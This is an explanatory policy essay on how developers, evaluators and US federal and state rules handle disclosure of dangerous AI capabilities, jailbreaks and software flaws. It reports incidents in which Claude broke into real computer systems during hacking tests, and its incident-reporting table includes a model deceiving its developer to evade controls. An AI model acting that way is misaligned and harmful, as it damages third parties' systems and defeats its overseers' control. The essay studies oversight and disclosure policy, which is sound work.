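The new terms still let Anthropic remove evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted and whether the redactions mattered to its findings, so readers at least know that important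 evidence is missing.

The public version of the August report shows how a true statement can leave out something important. It said that AI had made Anthropic's research less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic had a reason for caution, because it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

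In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low in July but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Some of the disagreement may come from how hard these capabilities are to measure. rud.is notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show further progress. So a developer may fail to report a capability because it can't measure it.

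Sometimes nobody outside the developer has access to a model. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that a month earlier, on 15 July, it had an internal model, Model 2, which it considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. A developer that published no such report could use a similar model for its own research without the public knowing it existed.

Inviting outsiders in can also reveal problems the developer missed. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. The company that built the tests meant to cut the model off from the internet, but a setup mistake left it connected. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), also from Anthropic, describes a fourth incident, from January 2026, that Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. Anthropic staff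 found the overlooked transcripts while preparing material for METR, and might not have found them otherwise. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

### What an insider could take

The clearest example of an insider keeping dangerous capabilities quiet for money is Peter Williams, who sold exploits to a Russian broker while running Trenchant, L3Harris's exploit business. He had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets. The judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, cryptocurrency and luxury goods, according to the Department of Justice.

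Williams admitted causing the company a loss of $35 million by selling components for up to $4 million, at most about 11% of that loss. An insider who didn't pay to develop something can profit by selling it for a small fraction of its value. A bounty could hardly have prevented this, because *B* in the earlier inequality is zero for most insiders. Their employer already owns the findings and pays them a salary to produce them.

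*The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that Williams gave personal reasons for the thefts, including burnout, years of depression and money problems. A convicted seller has a reason to emphasise hardship, but if his account is accurate, supporting struggling staff and limiting what one manager can copy would have helped more than raising any reward.

Staff at an AI company could take several valuable things. Model weights are worth the most, but they are very large files that developers guard closely. A description of how the filters work, or a list of jailbreaks the company hasn't yet fixed, might fit in an email. Anthropic's list of unpatched flaws found by Mythos Preview would be the easiest to sell, because exploit brokers already trade in such flaws and know how to test them. The contractors who check the reports need to see at least some of these flaws. Nothing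 suggests that anyone has sold one, but almost all of them were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model.

Evaluators may hold similar secrets, usually with smaller security budgets than developers. METR (2026) reported two attacks on its systems that year. In March, someone stole a key to publicly available models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. Giving evaluators wider access makes it harder for developers to hide dangerous capabilities, but it also puts information about those capabilities in more places where thieves could find it.

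### How the US government decides whether to keep a flaw

US agencies find and buy software flaws that they could either use for spying or report for repair. They are supposed to choose through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which an "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. The White House's 2017 charter for the process sets out these steps:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw checks whether it qualifies. The flaw must be newly discovered and not publicly known.
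2. The agency sends the details to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA) and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it.
3. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. Any agency with a stake then has five business days to agree or object.
4. If they disagree, their experts have seven business days to discuss it and look for a consensus.
5. The Equities Review Board considers the case. It meets monthly and includes the Treasury and the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security as well as intelligence agencies. It weighs the flaw's value for spying and law enforcement against the danger to its users, along with the effects on business and foreign relations. If the members can't reach consensus, they vote.
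6. An agency that objects to the result can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
7. If the government chooses disclosure, it aims to tell the software's maker within seven business days. If it keeps the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

The government's review process has a large gap, because an agreement with a private seller or a foreign partner can restrict what the government discloses. In 2016, after paying for a method to open an iPhone, the FBI said it hadn't bought the technical details and so had nothing to submit for review. The government also publishes little about the results. It said it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but didn't say how many it kept secret.

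AI could overload a process that decides on each flaw individually. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws within months, and an agency using a similar model might find as many. Melissa Hathaway, in an article whose abstract appears in Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), describes a growing tension between offensive and defensive interests as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws in the US and China. Anthropic faces no such review of the flaws its model finds and, like any private finder, can decide which software makers to tell and when.

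The charter never mentions AI findings. It would probably cover a vulnerability in the ordinary software around a model, such as a bug in the code that connects an assistant to a mailbox. It is doubtful that it covers jailbreaks. The charter defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include weak internal controls, but it excludes the misuse of a device's available features, and an official could argue that a jailbreak is such misuse. A dangerous capability falls outside the process because it isn't a weakness in an information system.

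Even if the charter covered jailbreaks, a board that meets monthly would often be too slow, because a jailbreak that lasts ten days could stop working before the next meeting.

US agencies may have little need for jailbreaks of American models, because they can ask the developer for less restricted access. They might be more tempted to keep quiet about a flaw in a foreign assistant that another government's officials use, since it could expose those officials' files. But reporting the flaw would protect any Americans who use the product. The equities process exists to settle this kind of conflict, and it would work reasonably well here if the flaw were in the software around the model.

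### The clearing house under the June 2026 executive order

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 created something that sounds closer to an equities process for AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed the Treasury to work with the NSA and other agencies to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. The clearinghouse coordinates searches for software vulnerabilities, checks the findings and helps distribute patches. Companies take part voluntarily.

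The "AI" in the name refers mainly to how people find the flaws. A company could submit a bug that Mythos Preview had found in a web browser, or a bug in the software around a chatbot. The order doesn't direct the clearing house to take reports of jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities, and its procedures for distributing patches would help little with a capability that nobody can patch. The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would handle jailbreaks.

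The White House launched the clearing house under the name Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Gold Eagle can't order companies to fix flaws, and that the administration hadn't said which agency would run it or how it would protect sensitive data. Data protection matters because a central collection of unpatched flaws would be a valuable target for thieves. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

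The order also sets up classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials may therefore learn about a hacking capability before almost anyone outside the company.

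The order says officials should share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't require them to weigh the government's use of a capability against the benefit of warning defenders. The NSA has an interest in both, since it protects government systems and breaks into foreign ones. In the equities process, other agencies can object when the NSA prefers secrecy. The order involves several of the same agencies in designing the tests, but gives them no comparable procedure for objecting if the NSA wants to keep a result secret.

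CNAS would go further for jailbreaks. Besides the testing process described earlier, it wants CAISI and the NSA to meet developers monthly and to authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the risk. But it doesn't address what should happen if an intelligence agency wants to use a reported jailbreak. A finder who suspected that a report might be used for spying would have another reason to keep quiet, so such a process would need a firm promise to tell the developer.

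### What state laws require developers to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most computationally demanding models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four parts of the law's definition of an incident require actual harm. The table applies that definition to several possible events.

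| Event | Must the developer report it as an incident? |
|---|---|
| An outsider finds a universal jailbreak and nobody uses it | No |
| Staff discover a new dangerous capability in testing | No |
| Someone steals the weights and nobody gets hurt | No |
| Someone steals the weights and this results in death or injury | Yes |
| The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury | Yes |
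| A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, results in harm | Yes |
| Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to evade controls, showing a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. A jailbreak that could lead to such an incident isn't reportable if no one has used it.

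The four incidents in which Claude broke into real systems probably didn't meet California's standard for disclosure either. Anthropic describes no deaths or injuries, and the models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic published the incidents anyway, which suggests that its own standard is broader, at least for some incidents.

New capabilities can come to light through other parts of SB 53. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send state officials summaries of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months, though these needn't be published. A biological capability discovered in testing could appear in either document if the developer judged the risk serious enough. But the law sets no 15-day deadline for reporting the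 discovery itself, and developers may redact public documents to protect trade secrets or public safety.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The broader version legislators passed in 2025 counted a critical failure of technical controls as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been harmed. A powerful universal jailbreak might well have met that test. Later amendments brought the definition close to California's, so an unused jailbreak or a newly found capability would generally not be reportable as an incident in New York either.

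Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and resembles the other two laws. If it defines an incident in the same way, developers don't have to report an unused jailbreak or a new capability there either. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first such requirement in any state. An auditor might notice that a developer had recorded a dangerous capability and then ignored its own safety framework. That would make hiding a written record riskier, but it might also give a developer that fears lawsuits another reason not to write one.

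Employees may be able to disclose more than their employer has to report. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if no incident has occurred. A safety tester whose company was hiding a dangerous biological capability could report it to California's attorney general and be legally protected from retaliation, provided they had reasonable cause to believe the danger was that serious.
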